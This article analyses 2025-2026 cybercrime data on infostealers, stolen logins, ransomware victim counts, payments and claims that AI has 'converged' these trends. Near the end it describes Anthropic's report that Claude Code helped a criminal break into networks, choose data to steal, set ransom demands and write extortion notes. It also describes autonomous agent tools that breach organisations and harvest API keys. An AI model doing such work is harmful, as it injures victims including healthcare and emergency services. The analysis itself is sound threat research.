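In 2025, police disrupted two of the most widely used infostealers. In May, authorities seized 2,500 domains belonging to Lumma and wiped its central servers. Its administrators' identities became public in August. Rhadamanthys gained customers after the action against Lumma, but police disrupted it in November. Help Net Security, reporting Flashpoint's findings, says that criminals had switched to other infostealers by January 2026, when a new version of Vidar was the most widely used.

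An infostealer's customers can switch products fairly easily because they rent the malware and already know how to get people to run it. They may lose access to data on the seized servers and have to set up a new account, but they infect the next victim in much the same way.

Flashpoint's figures suggest that the takedowns had a limited effect on total infections, which fell by about 9% from the first half of 2025 to the second, then rose well above their earlier level in 2026. Lumma is again one of the three most common infostealers in Flashpoint's midyear report, along with Vidar and StealC, though this includes clones such as Remus.

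Stolen data also stays on sale after police shut down the servers that collected it. Digital IT News' *Ontinue 2H 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Released* describes a 72% increase in underground listings of credentials linked to Lumma. Some of these listings may have been for old logs, since sellers had good reason to clear their stock.

The takedowns may still have helped. Infections might have risen sooner without them, and publicly identifying administrators could discourage others from starting similar businesses. But the benefits seem to have lasted only months.

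### How many break-ins begin with a stolen login

Flashpoint calls identity the "primary exploit vector" and says that criminals have moved from breaking in to logging in. Two 2026 studies of actual intrusions found that they began with software flaws much more often than with stolen logins.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, police and insurers, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations in 2025. Both sets of percentages cover only cases where investigators could tell how the attack began.

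| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Using a stolen login | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing, mainly by email | 16% | 6% |
| Deceiving someone directly, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Taking over another group's access | no separate figure | 10% |

Both studies also found that the share beginning with a stolen login had fallen, the opposite of what Flashpoint's account would suggest. Mandiant's figure was 16% in 2024. Verizon's was 22% a year earlier, according to Passwork. Security Point Break (2026) explains that part of Verizon's fall comes from its new separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. But even with all the pretexting cases added back, the stolen-login share would be only 19%.

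These figures may understate the problem. An intruder who logs in with a real password leaves fewer traces than one who exploits a flaw, so stolen logins may be more common among the cases that investigators couldn't explain. When intruders got their access from another group, that group may also have used a stolen login. Access from another group was the most common starting point in Mandiant's ransomware cases, at 30%, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), but Mandiant's examples of how the first group gets in are malicious advertisements and fake browser updates.

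Flashpoint's claim looks stronger if "identity" also covers people tricked into giving access away. Verizon's figures for stolen logins, phishing and pretexting add up to 35%, slightly more than its figure for software flaws. But some phishing messages install malware without stealing a password, and very little of the 35% involves infostealers.

Stolen logins matter more once an attack is under way. SpyCloud, summarising Verizon's full report, says they were involved in 39% of all breaches. Intruders often collect passwords inside a network to reach more of its computers, so many of these logins were probably never in an infostealer log.

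SpyCloud also highlights Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or leaked credentials in the year before the attack, and that half of those victims had one in the 95 days before it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because smaller organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, and a company with seven leaks at random times would have an 88% chance of at least one in any 95-day period. To show that leaks lead to ransomware, Verizon would need to compare the victims with similar companies that weren't attacked.

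Verizon's 13% represents about 2,600 breaches, compared with Flashpoint's 3.3 billion stolen credentials. Verizon doesn't learn about every breach, but the vast majority of stolen credentials clearly never lead to one. Many must belong to people whose computers never connect to a company network. The countries with the most infections in 2025 were India, Brazil, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States. A criminal who takes over someone's social media account or spends their savings does harm that a study of breaches at organisations would miss.

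### Passkeys and other defences

The best replacement for a password is probably a passkey, a secret key stored on the user's phone, computer or security key, or in a password manager. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it to prove it has the key. The key never reaches the website, so a phishing page has no password to collect. The device also checks the website's address and won't sign in to an imitation.

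Passkeys don't prevent cookie theft, because the website still gives the browser a session cookie after the user logs in. An infostealer can copy that cookie no matter how secure the login was.

Device-bound sessions are designed to fix this. The browser creates another secret key and stores it in hardware, where malware can't easily copy it. The website issues cookies that last only a few minutes, and the browser has to use the key to get each new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it until it expires, but can't renew it. Most of the cookies in a log would therefore expire before anyone bought it.

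Both methods have limits. Malware that stays on the infected computer can act through the victim's own browser, where the key is available. Many websites also let people who lose their passkey log in with a password or an emailed link, which a thief can also use. Device-bound sessions work only if both the browser and the website support them, and they don't protect tokens that one online service stores for another.

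In its midyear report, Flashpoint recommends hardware security keys, short sessions and a ban on saving passwords in company browsers. It also advises companies to cancel an employee's sessions automatically when their details appear in a log. The measures are sensible, but Flashpoint gives no figures for how many break-ins they prevent. Going by Verizon's and Mandiant's numbers, even perfect protection against stolen logins would have blocked the first step in only about one in ten of the break-ins the two companies studied, though it would also have made it harder for other intruders to move around once inside.

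Many organisations haven't taken simpler precautions. According to SpyCloud's summary of Verizon's findings, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on a cloud computing service with its second factor switched off. An old password from a log may be enough for a criminal to get into such an account without a session cookie.

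## Ransomware and extortion without encryption

Flashpoint's ransomware figures count attacks on named organisations, so they come closer to measuring harm than its counts of posts or passwords. Its *2025 Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists 5,742 attacks in 2024, and the company recorded 8,835 in 2025. For the first half of 2026 it reported 6,256 victims, 45% more than a year earlier. But these numbers come from lists that criminals write, and some criminals make up victims.

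### From access to demand

Suppose an affiliate of a ransomware-as-a-service group has bought access to the network of the bookkeeper's employer. The affiliate looks for valuable files, administrator passwords and backups. They copy the files out and try to destroy the backups, because a company that can restore its systems has less reason to pay. Then they run the group's software, which encrypts the company's files and leaves a note explaining how to get in touch.

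During negotiations, the group gives the company a price and a deadline. If the company pays, usually in cryptocurrency, it gets a key to unlock the files and a promise that nobody will publish the stolen copies. If it refuses, the group posts the company's name and data on its leak site.

In April 2026, a rival gang leaked the internal records of one such group, KryBit. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) reports that KryBit had two administrators and five affiliates, who were to keep 80% of each ransom. In about two weeks, the group had gathered 20 potential victims. It had taken 10 to 250 gigabytes of data from each and demanded $40,000 to $100,000, but none had paid.

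In extortion without encryption, the attacker copies the victim's files and demands payment without encrypting the originals. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) explains that this appeals to attackers because encryption software is expensive to maintain, easier to detect and not much use against a company with good backups. Attackers who don't need the software also don't have to pay a developer.

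FulcrumSec, a group that appeared in late 2025, has claimed 21 victims this way. It gets in with stolen or exposed cloud credentials, then downloads whole databases. In several cases it found the credentials in the victim's log files. GuidePoint Security saw no ransomware in any of the group's known operations.

The weakness of extortion without encryption is that the attacker can offer only a promise to delete the stolen data. A company can test a decryption key, but it can't check that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), based on cases Coveware handled for victims, found that only 15% of victims paid in the second quarter of 2026 when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it.

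A few of these victims paid very large sums. The average payment across all of Coveware's cases was about $1.88 million that quarter, while the median was $150,000. Coveware attributes much of the gap to Silent Ransom, a group that stole confidential legal records from prominent law firms and threatened to publish them.

#### How common it is

There is no good figure for the share of extortion that happens without encryption. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* reports that 94% of incidents in 2025 involved data theft, but most gangs both steal and encrypt data, so this is a poor measure of how many incidents involved no encryption.

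Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security managers whose organisations had been hit by ransomware. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of these attacks, up from 50% a year earlier, so at most 44% were extortion without encryption. The true share must be lower, because the 44% also includes attacks that defenders stopped before any data was encrypted. The survey may also miss some cases, since a manager whose company suffered only data theft might not call it ransomware.

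The rise from 50% to 56% is also a reason to doubt that encryption is disappearing. GuidePoint Security says only that data extortion is "slowly gaining ground".

### How trackers count victims

Flashpoint's midyear count covers organisations "announced on ransomware blogs and dark web leak sites", so it leaves out many victims. GuidePoint Security, which counts victims in a similar way, notes that almost all groups offer to keep a victim's name off the site if the victim pays by a deadline. Some groups remove the name after payment, and some never publish all their victims.

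Some leak-site listings are also misleading. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports, citing the security company Arete, that several groups reposted old victims in 2025 or copied them from other groups' sites. A group may also claim a large company as a victim after breaking into only a small part of it.

The counts also cover more than ransomware. GuidePoint Security includes groups that only steal data, and some that don't break in but make new demands using data from old attacks.

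Flashpoint's breakdown by type of group is also uncertain. Flashpoint attributes over 87% of the attacks in 2025 to ransomware-as-a-service groups, and Help Net Security lists Clop among them, with 529 attacks. But Europol describes Clop as a closed group that carries out its own attacks. Reclassifying Clop's attacks would lower the share to about 81%.

#### The invented victims of 0APT

A group called 0APT appeared in late January 2026 and named about 200 victims in its first week. GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026) concluded that the list mixed made-up company names with real companies that the group had never attacked. Anyone who tried to download the "stolen" files probably got an endless stream of random data, which looks much like a huge encrypted file.

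KryBit later broke into 0APT's servers and published what it found. According to Halcyon, the access logs confirmed that 0APT had invented all of its first 190-plus victims. 0APT had been running the leak site from an Android phone.

Gangs have several reasons to claim attacks that never happened. 0APT initially charged affiliates a deposit of one bitcoin to join, so it may have been trying to defraud other criminals. A similar group, Mogilevich, admitted in 2024 that it was a fraud and claimed to have taken at least $85,000 from would-be partners. Others hope to frighten companies that can't tell whether they have been attacked.

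Flashpoint nevertheless ranks 0APT third among all ransomware groups in the first half of 2026, with 550 victims. That is about 9% of the 6,256 victims that Flashpoint called "verified" in its August press release, which came four months after the leak. Some of the later claims could be real. CyberScoop quotes a researcher who saw other gangs start with fake lists and later attack real victims. But in April Halcyon still considered 0APT's claims about legitimate companies unreliable.

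Without 0APT, the total would be 5,706 and the increase would be 32% instead of 45%. An unexplained "32%" also appears at the top of Flashpoint's ransomware page, which may be a coincidence. Further down, the page still lists a 45% increase but gives the number of victims as 5,410, which conflicts with the total that includes 0APT.

#### Other counts

GuidePoint Security also tracks leak sites, and its figures show a smaller rise in 2026. Its *2025 Shattered Records* (2026) counted 7,515 victims in 2025, up 58%. Security Point Break's *Ransomware Victims Climb in Q1 as Threat Landscape Shifts* (2026) gives GuidePoint's count for the first quarter of 2026.

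| Tracker | All of 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change between half-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | 8,835 | about 4,310 (implied by the 45% rise) | 6,256 | 45% |
| Flashpoint, without 0APT | 8,835 | about 4,310 | 5,706 | 32% |
| GuidePoint Security | 7,515 | 3,654 | 4,414 | 21% |

The two companies agree that 2025 was much worse than 2024, so that increase is probably real. But Flashpoint's total was 18% higher than GuidePoint's in 2025 and 42% higher in the first half of 2026, and 0APT explains only part of the difference. For Qilin, the largest group, Flashpoint counts 901 victims and GuidePoint 659, although both are presumably reading the same leak site. Their counts for The Gentlemen, another large group, are closer, at 476 and 459.

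GuidePoint says it checks for duplicates and leaves out political hackers and sellers of stolen data, which may account for some of the gap. Its count of 2,135 for the first quarter of 2026 is close to the 2,122 in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026), which described the volume of attacks as stabilising. A rise of about a fifth is therefore a safer estimate for the half-year than Flashpoint's 45%.

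FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious payments, identified 1,476 ransomware incidents in 2024, about a quarter of Flashpoint's worldwide count for that year and slightly fewer than the 1,512 it identified in 2023. FinCEN relies on American financial institutions to notice incidents, which they are most likely to do when money moves. Its data may therefore miss victims who refuse to pay. But many victims who pay quickly are not listed on leak sites.

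### Payments to ransomware groups

In its midyear report, Flashpoint contrasts the 45% rise in victims with falling revenue. Citing Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, it says ransom payments fell by about 8% to $820 million and a record low of 28% of victims paid.

These results are for calendar year 2025, not the first half of 2026 as Flashpoint presents them. BeInCrypto reported them on 26 February 2026, four months before the half-year ended. Flashpoint therefore compared victims from one period with payments from another, and SiliconANGLE repeated the comparison. Chainalysis itself reported the 8% fall alongside a 50% rise in claimed victims during 2025.

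Even the 8% fall may disappear, because Chainalysis keeps identifying payments after it publishes its totals. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis's total for 2024 grew from $813 million to $892 million. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to grow in the same way, to about $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024, so revenue was probably flat.

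The best available evidence for the first half of 2026 covers only two groups. GuidePoint Security compared their income with a year earlier, using data from TRM Labs, another company that traces cryptocurrency.

| Group | Payments, first half of 2025 | Payments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Akira | 78, worth over $42 million | 39, worth $8.7 million |
| Qilin | 65, worth $26.8 million | 43, worth $19.9 million |

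Akira's income had depended on a single flaw in SonicWall devices, which companies use for remote access, and it attacked fewer organisations once that opportunity had passed. More surprisingly, Qilin's income fell by a quarter while its listed victims doubled, from 326 to 659. Its payment rate fell from about one for every five listed victims to one for every fifteen. Later tracing may add to the 2026 totals, but it would have to find many missing payments to reverse these declines.

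#### Why more victims can bring in less money

A gang's revenue depends on how many victims pay and how much they pay, and both can change while the number of attacks grows. In GuidePoint Security's experience, companies now pay mainly when the attacker has destroyed their backups and they have no other way to recover. An inexperienced affiliate who fails to find the backups adds the victim's name to the leak site but earns nothing. Corsin Camichel, whose service eCrime.ch supplied the victim counts, told Chainalysis that gangs had also turned to smaller companies, hoping to be paid faster.

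Refusals to pay can also directly increase the count of victims. If there were 1,000 attacks in a year and 60% of victims paid quickly enough to stay off the leak sites, trackers would count 400 victims. If the next year had the same number of attacks but only 30% paid in time, they would count 700, a rise of 75%. Real gangs are less consistent than this, but part of the growth since 2024 could reflect fewer victims paying, which would be an improvement.

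Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary widely. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis' figures as 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. Chainalysis links the fall to the surge in claimed victims, so false claims may have exaggerated it. Among Coveware's clients, 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* (2025). But Sophos' survey (2026) found that 48% of organisations paid when attackers had encrypted their data. Sophos' figure is higher partly because it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything.

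Ransom payments are also a poor measure of the damage. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion, mostly because factories stopped production. That is three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis had traced for the year.

### Insiders and deceived staff

Flashpoint's March report claimed that ransomware groups increasingly target people instead of systems. Its main number, 91,321 "instances" of insider recruitment in 2025, counts posts and discussions, not employees who agreed to help.

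Many of the posts may have nothing to do with ransomware. Of the posts that named an industry, 42% targeted telecoms companies, whose employees can transfer a customer's phone number to a fraudster so the fraudster receives the customer's login codes. Ian Gray of Flashpoint said the posts often read like job advertisements and specify the access wanted, such as help-desk tools or a corporate dashboard.

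There are far fewer documented cases. Help Net Security mentions bribed military contractors, North Koreans who got jobs under false identities, and an employee of a cybersecurity organisation who gave screenshots of internal dashboards to the group Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. The last case is the closest to what Flashpoint describes, but none of the three clearly involves an employee letting a ransomware gang into the network. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes a more direct approach, in which a member of the Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom. The offer shows that gangs try to recruit insiders, but not that they often succeed.

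Deceiving employees is much better documented. A caller might pretend to be the bookkeeper from the earlier example, tell the company's help desk they have lost their phone, and ask it to send login codes to a new one. Veeam (2025) reported that three groups known for this kind of impersonation, Scattered Spider, Silent Ransom and ShinyHunters, dominated the second quarter of 2025. In April 2026 a senior member of Scattered Spider, Tyler Buchanan, pleaded guilty in the United States. GuidePoint Security reports that he admitted organising fraudulent text messages that compromised at least a dozen large technology companies.

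It's less clear how much ransomware now begins with deception. In Sophos' survey, malicious emails and phishing caused half of all attacks, while the share caused by software flaws fell by 14 percentage points to 18%. Verizon and Mandiant found that flaws were the most common way in, but they studied break-ins of all kinds and relied largely on investigators. Sophos' survey of managers may be less accurate about how an attack began, but it covers only ransomware.

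### How much ransomware depends on AI

The best-known estimate of the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI, about 80%, is wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and stated that "AI drives 80%" of them. Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, wrote the working paper, which is dated April 2025.

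The paper reached this figure by labelling gangs as "AI-enabled", not by identifying AI use in individual attacks. It lists eight such groups, including LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548. Their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, or 80.83% of the total. So if the authors believed that a gang used AI for anything, they counted all of its attacks.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For Akira's 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page that describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is after the period the paper covers. It also calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered, but these 2017 programs spread automatically by following fixed instructions. The label is best supported for FunkSec, which used AI to develop its encryption software, according to GuidePoint Security. But FunkSec accounted for only 74 of the attacks, under 3%, and GuidePoint considers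 it another group that invented victims.

The statistic spread anyway. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security news site in September, Sivesind (2025) wrote that it "isn't theoretical" and that criminals were deploying agentic AI from reconnaissance through to extortion.

Later that year, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper nearly complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked its methods. MIT Sloan then withdrew it, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. Those behind the paper replied that it did not assert a definitive global percentage, which is hard to accept given its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that MIT promised a revised version and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

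Beaumont was right that investigators were mostly finding familiar methods, such as stolen logins and unpatched flaws. But he overstated his case a little. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him saying "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", and FunkSec's software is a counterexample.

#### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have produced a better percentage since then. Flashpoint came close to the old claim in its midyear report, which said that ransomware groups "aggressively deployed" autonomous systems in the first half of 2026, but it didn't say how many attacks involved them. Other companies made more modest claims about the same six months. Recorded Future (2026) found that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible but "remained mostly additive" to established methods. GuidePoint Security wrote that widespread new uses of AI had "not yet come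 to fruition".

GuidePoint saw gangs using AI after the break-in. FulcrumSec sent one victim a step-by-step explanation of how to link its customers' names to their bank accounts, driving licences and other records across several databases. The group had little time to understand a complicated system, so GuidePoint thinks it used a language model. This is an inference from the quality of the message, and a skilled database engineer might have written the explanation without AI.

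DragonForce tells its victims it has lawyers on staff. GuidePoint considers this almost certainly false and suspects that the legal advice comes from a language model. The advice only has to sound plausible to frighten a company about its legal obligations.

Arete (2026), a firm that responds to attacks for victims, also reports that gangs appear to be using AI more often to find the most valuable information in stolen files. Reading 250 gigabytes of documents used to take people a long time, so many victims could reasonably hope that a gang would miss the most damaging ones. AI makes that hope much less reasonable. This matters most in extortion without encryption, where the contents of the files are the attacker's only leverage.

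## Whether AI, identity theft and ransomware have converged

When Flashpoint's chief executive, Josh Lefkowitz, said that cybercrime had reached "total convergence", he could have meant at least three things.

The weakest meaning of convergence is that the same attacks now combine AI, stolen logins and ransomware. An attacker might buy a bookkeeper's password, use AI to find the most damaging client files and demand a ransom. A stronger meaning is that each trend makes the others grow, as when more stolen passwords lead to more ransomware. The strongest is that AI has joined the separate trades into one system that gets from a stolen password to a ransom largely by itself.

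Flashpoint seems to have meant that all three have converged. In the March press release, it wrote that automation, stolen identity and software flaws "reinforce one another", while Lefkowitz described a "single, high-velocity threat engine". In its August blog post on the midyear report, Flashpoint described the convergence of "AI engines and initial access vectors" (ways into a network), a narrower claim that leaves out ransomware.

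### Flashpoint's argument

Flashpoint never sets out its reasoning step by step, but it seems to rely on five premises:

1. Criminals have AI systems that can carry out whole attacks.
2. Stolen logins are their main way into companies.
3. They exploit new software flaws faster than before, partly because of AI.
4. Extortion increasingly relies on stolen logins and insiders instead of encryption.
5. Each of these changes strengthens the others.

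Without the last premise, the argument shows only that four bad things are happening at once, but the press release gives no figures for that premise.

The premise about AI has become more plausible since March. In addition to the cases from Anthropic and Cisco Talos, the security company Palo Alto Networks studied Chinese-speaking attackers who used an open-source tool called Cairn in August and September 2026. They gave it a target and a goal, and it planned and ran the rest. *Cybercrime forums now sell victims’ profiles, not just their passwords* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter that summarises the research, reports that Cairn carried out 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and got access or data at ten of them. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar finding by Gambit Security. Those agents also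 made money without a ransom in view, by planting software on shopping sites to copy customers' card details.

The premises about logins and extortion are weaker. Verizon and Mandiant both found that break-ins began with software flaws far more often than with stolen logins. Sophos' latest ransomware survey found that encryption had become slightly more common.

Flashpoint's claims about logins and flaws are also in some tension. A criminal needs only a working password or a good exploit to get in, so at the start of an attack the two are mostly substitutes, and growth in one could reduce demand for the other. Later in an attack, the two can complement each other. Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, points out that a stolen login can turn a moderately serious flaw into a critical one, because some flaws are useful only to someone who is already inside.

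### Software flaws and the time to attack

Help Net Security reports that Flashpoint counted 44,509 newly disclosed flaws in 2025. About a third of them, 14,593, had public exploit code, which demonstrates or carries out an attack. Flashpoint confirmed that attackers had used 466, about 1% of the total.

That last figure is one of the few from Flashpoint that another company's data closely match. VulnCheck (2026), which tracks exploits, also found that attackers had used 1% of the flaws from 2025, and BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* gives the number as 422. Even if all 466 flaws had public exploit code, attackers used only about 3% of the flaws with such code, so its existence is a poor guide to actual attacks.

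In the first half of 2026, the share of flaws with exploit code fell to 19% (4,015 of 21,667). Newer flaws have had less time for someone to write an exploit, but this probably explains little of the fall. Flashpoint's review of the first half of 2025 found that 97% of the flaws with exploit information already had it on the day of disclosure, although a mid-year review would miss exploits that appeared later.

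A comparison with the same point a year earlier avoids this problem. The blog post *Is 2025 The Worst Year in Cybercrime History?* (psilvasprophecies, 2025) gives Flashpoint's count for the first half of 2025 as more than 7,000 exploitable flaws. If both counts measure the same thing, the number fell by over 40% in a year.

AI, identity theft and ransomware may well not have converged. Flashpoint's 2025 figure covered "publicly available" exploit code, but its August 2026 blog post refers to "functional" code. This is a stricter test, because a lot of public code only proves that a flaw exists. Flashpoint's percentages for 2025 are also inconsistent, at 60% for the first half and 33% for the whole year. The fall might therefore not be real, but these numbers don't show that AI is flooding the internet with exploit code.

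#### How quickly attackers move

Flashpoint's evidence for faster attacks consists mainly of striking cases. Criminals exploited two flaws, Citrix Bleed 2 and React2Shell, on a large scale within hours of disclosure, and the US agency CISA set a one-day deadline for fixing them. But attackers can move this quickly without AI. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, they were exploiting the Log4Shell flaw within hours.

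In VulnCheck's data, which cover many more flaws, attackers had used about 29% of the known exploited flaws by the day of disclosure, according to BriefGlance. Nobody had published a description of these flaws before the attacks, so AI can't have sped the attacks up by turning a description into an exploit. AI could have helped someone discover the flaws, as when OpenAI's agents found one before they broke into Hugging Face, but VulnCheck's figure doesn't measure how often that happens.

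Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) makes the most direct claim about AI, that attackers are using automation and AI-assisted tools to shorten the time between disclosure and attack. Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* adds that Rapid7 counted 8,539 serious flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Rapid7's press release (2026) is unclear about how many of them attackers used. One line says newly exploited flaws jumped "from 8% to 40%", and another says "by up to 40%", a much smaller change.

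Counts of serious flaws vary by source. SiliconANGLE reports that just over 34% of the flaws Flashpoint recorded in the first half of 2026 were critical or high in severity. That is about 7,400 in six months, fewer than Rapid7 found in three months.

Recorded Future is more careful about AI's role. It says that AI-assisted research has increased the number of reported flaws, and that this "could further compress" the time available for fixing them. More reports give defenders more work even if criminals don't use AI. But how much AI has shortened the time to attack is still mostly a matter of opinion.

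### Whether the trends rise together

In Flashpoint's own data, stolen logins, AI and ransomware often don't grow together, though they normally would if they strongly reinforced each other. Infostealers collected 6% fewer credentials in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while the number of ransomware victims rose 45%. After police disrupted Lumma in May 2025, infections fell about 9% from the first half of the year to the second, but ransomware victims rose about 5%.

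This test is crude. A ransomware gang needs only a few good logins, so a small change in a total of billions may not matter, and logins stolen in May could still work in November. But if the connection were as strong as Flashpoint suggests, it should be easier to see.

Bitsight tracked 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Pogorelec reports that discussion of AI rose by 45% while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Police action and moves to private channels probably explain part of the drop, so ransomware itself did not necessarily halve. Still, forum members were not talking about AI and ransomware as one subject.

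The best statistical evidence for reinforcement concerns initial access brokers and ransomware, not AI. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis looked at days in 2025 when brokers received unusually large payments. Over the next 30 days, ransom payments and the number of American victims on leak sites were both higher than normal. Chainalysis therefore suggests that payments to brokers can give early warning of attacks.

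This makes sense, because gangs buy access before they attack. But ransom payments began to rise almost immediately, and a gang is unlikely to break in, steal files and collect a ransom within a day of buying access. Gangs may also spend more on access when ransoms are coming in, which could explain part of the pattern. Brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who don't use ransomware.

### Attacks and services that connect the trends

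Individual cases provide much better evidence of convergence than the totals do.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, throughout an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped to collect logins and break into networks, and chose which data to take. It also analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the files rather than encrypting them.

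In this campaign, one person combined AI, stolen logins and extortion without encryption, which is nearly everything in Flashpoint's account. The campaign happened months before the surge in illicit AI discussions, so the combination Flashpoint described was already real. But a person was still directing it, and Anthropic was almost the only source for how much of the work Claude did.

Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 versions of file-encrypting software. This is good evidence that the same criminals use all three, though it doesn't by itself show how much the AI helped.

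#### AI-written profiles of infected computers

A different kind of link appeared in November 2026, when Hudson Rock, which tracks infostealers, described a marketplace that uses AI to make stolen logs easier to shop for. In *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*, Markovic (2026) writes that each infected computer comes with a description of its apparent owner, their employer and the accounts worth buying. Buyers can search these profiles in ordinary language.

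In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's log was one of thousands, and its buyer had to notice the employer's name. On this marketplace, the profile might show that someone in the household keeps a company's accounts. BagheeraAltered mentions a listing for a defence contractor's household computer, the kind of machine a buyer might otherwise overlook. Another listing, for what was probably the reception computer at a Canadian eye clinic, offered 11 passwords and 574 cookies for $10.

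Hudson Rock recognised several of the logs from its own records, so at least part of the stock is real. Some came from computers infected within the previous day. The operator claims to have tens of millions of logs, but Hudson Rock hasn't verified that number or confirmed any sales.

Genesis Market, a shop for stolen data that police closed in 2023, already let buyers search by location and type of account. AI adds a description, which saves experienced buyers time and helps beginners recognise something valuable. This could well make stolen logins more useful to ransomware gangs, but nobody has yet traced a ransomware attack to one of these profiles.

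#### Stolen keys that pay for AI

Stolen credentials can also help criminals use AI. Bitsight found a hacking tool, MONST3R-AI, that runs on stolen API keys and uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The seller claims the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 computers, which Bitsight can't verify. Bitsight thinks the tool would be effective even if only a small share of these findings were accurate.

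Criminals can also use AI to steal API keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes a campaign that Amazon detected on its decoy servers. The attackers used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX to look for keys in other companies' AI applications. The FBI said in a November alert that criminals and other attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August.

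Together, these two cases come closer to the reinforcement Flashpoint describes than anything in its own reports. Criminals use stolen keys to pay for AI agents, which can then steal more keys. The theft can be fast. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attack by a group of agents working for someone who was after money. But no one has shown the same criminals completing the whole cycle. Amazon saw attempts on decoys rather than real victims, and Bitsight saw a product for sale.

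AI also gives criminals new bait. Bitsight found forum members studying a campaign that used about 7,600 fake projects on GitHub to spread malware. More than 800 of the projects posed as add-ons for AI tools.

Some supposed links are only claims. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) describes an advertisement for software that would sort infected computers by their resources and use them to run AI. Such software would link malware and AI directly, but the only evidence for it is that advertisement.

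### Stolen logins before generative AI

Criminals were using stolen logins for ransomware long before they had useful AI, as in the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast.

On 29 April 2021, an intruder logged in to the company's network through a remote-access account that was no longer in use but still worked and did not require a second factor. Mandiant, which investigated the attack, later found the account's password in a batch of leaked passwords on the dark web. An employee may have reused it on another website that had been hacked, though investigators couldn't be sure.

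About a week later, on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note. The attackers had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted some of the company's computers. They were working with DarkSide, a ransomware-as-a-service group. Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution, which led to panic buying and fuel shortages. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

One attack in 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, combined a stolen password, rented ransomware, data theft and damage to critical infrastructure, but did not involve AI. If convergence only means that malware, stolen identity and attacks on infrastructure are used together, it had already happened by then.

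Colonial was not an isolated case. According to Rapid7, the marketplace Russian Market sold remote access to hacked computers from 2020 to 2024, and buyers often used that access for ransomware. Comparitech examined a leaked database from RAMP, a forum for ransomware criminals, and found 333 threads selling access to company networks, alongside 14 ransomware-as-a-service programmes looking for affiliates. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) presents data on the "value chain" that leads from infected computers to the sale of access.

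### A service economy

Flashpoint's own Ian Gray gave one of the best arguments against the strongest version of convergence. When the midyear report came out in August 2026, he told SiliconANGLE that cybercrime "continues to operate as a service economy, with specialization at every stage". He also recommended studying the relationships between groups of criminals.

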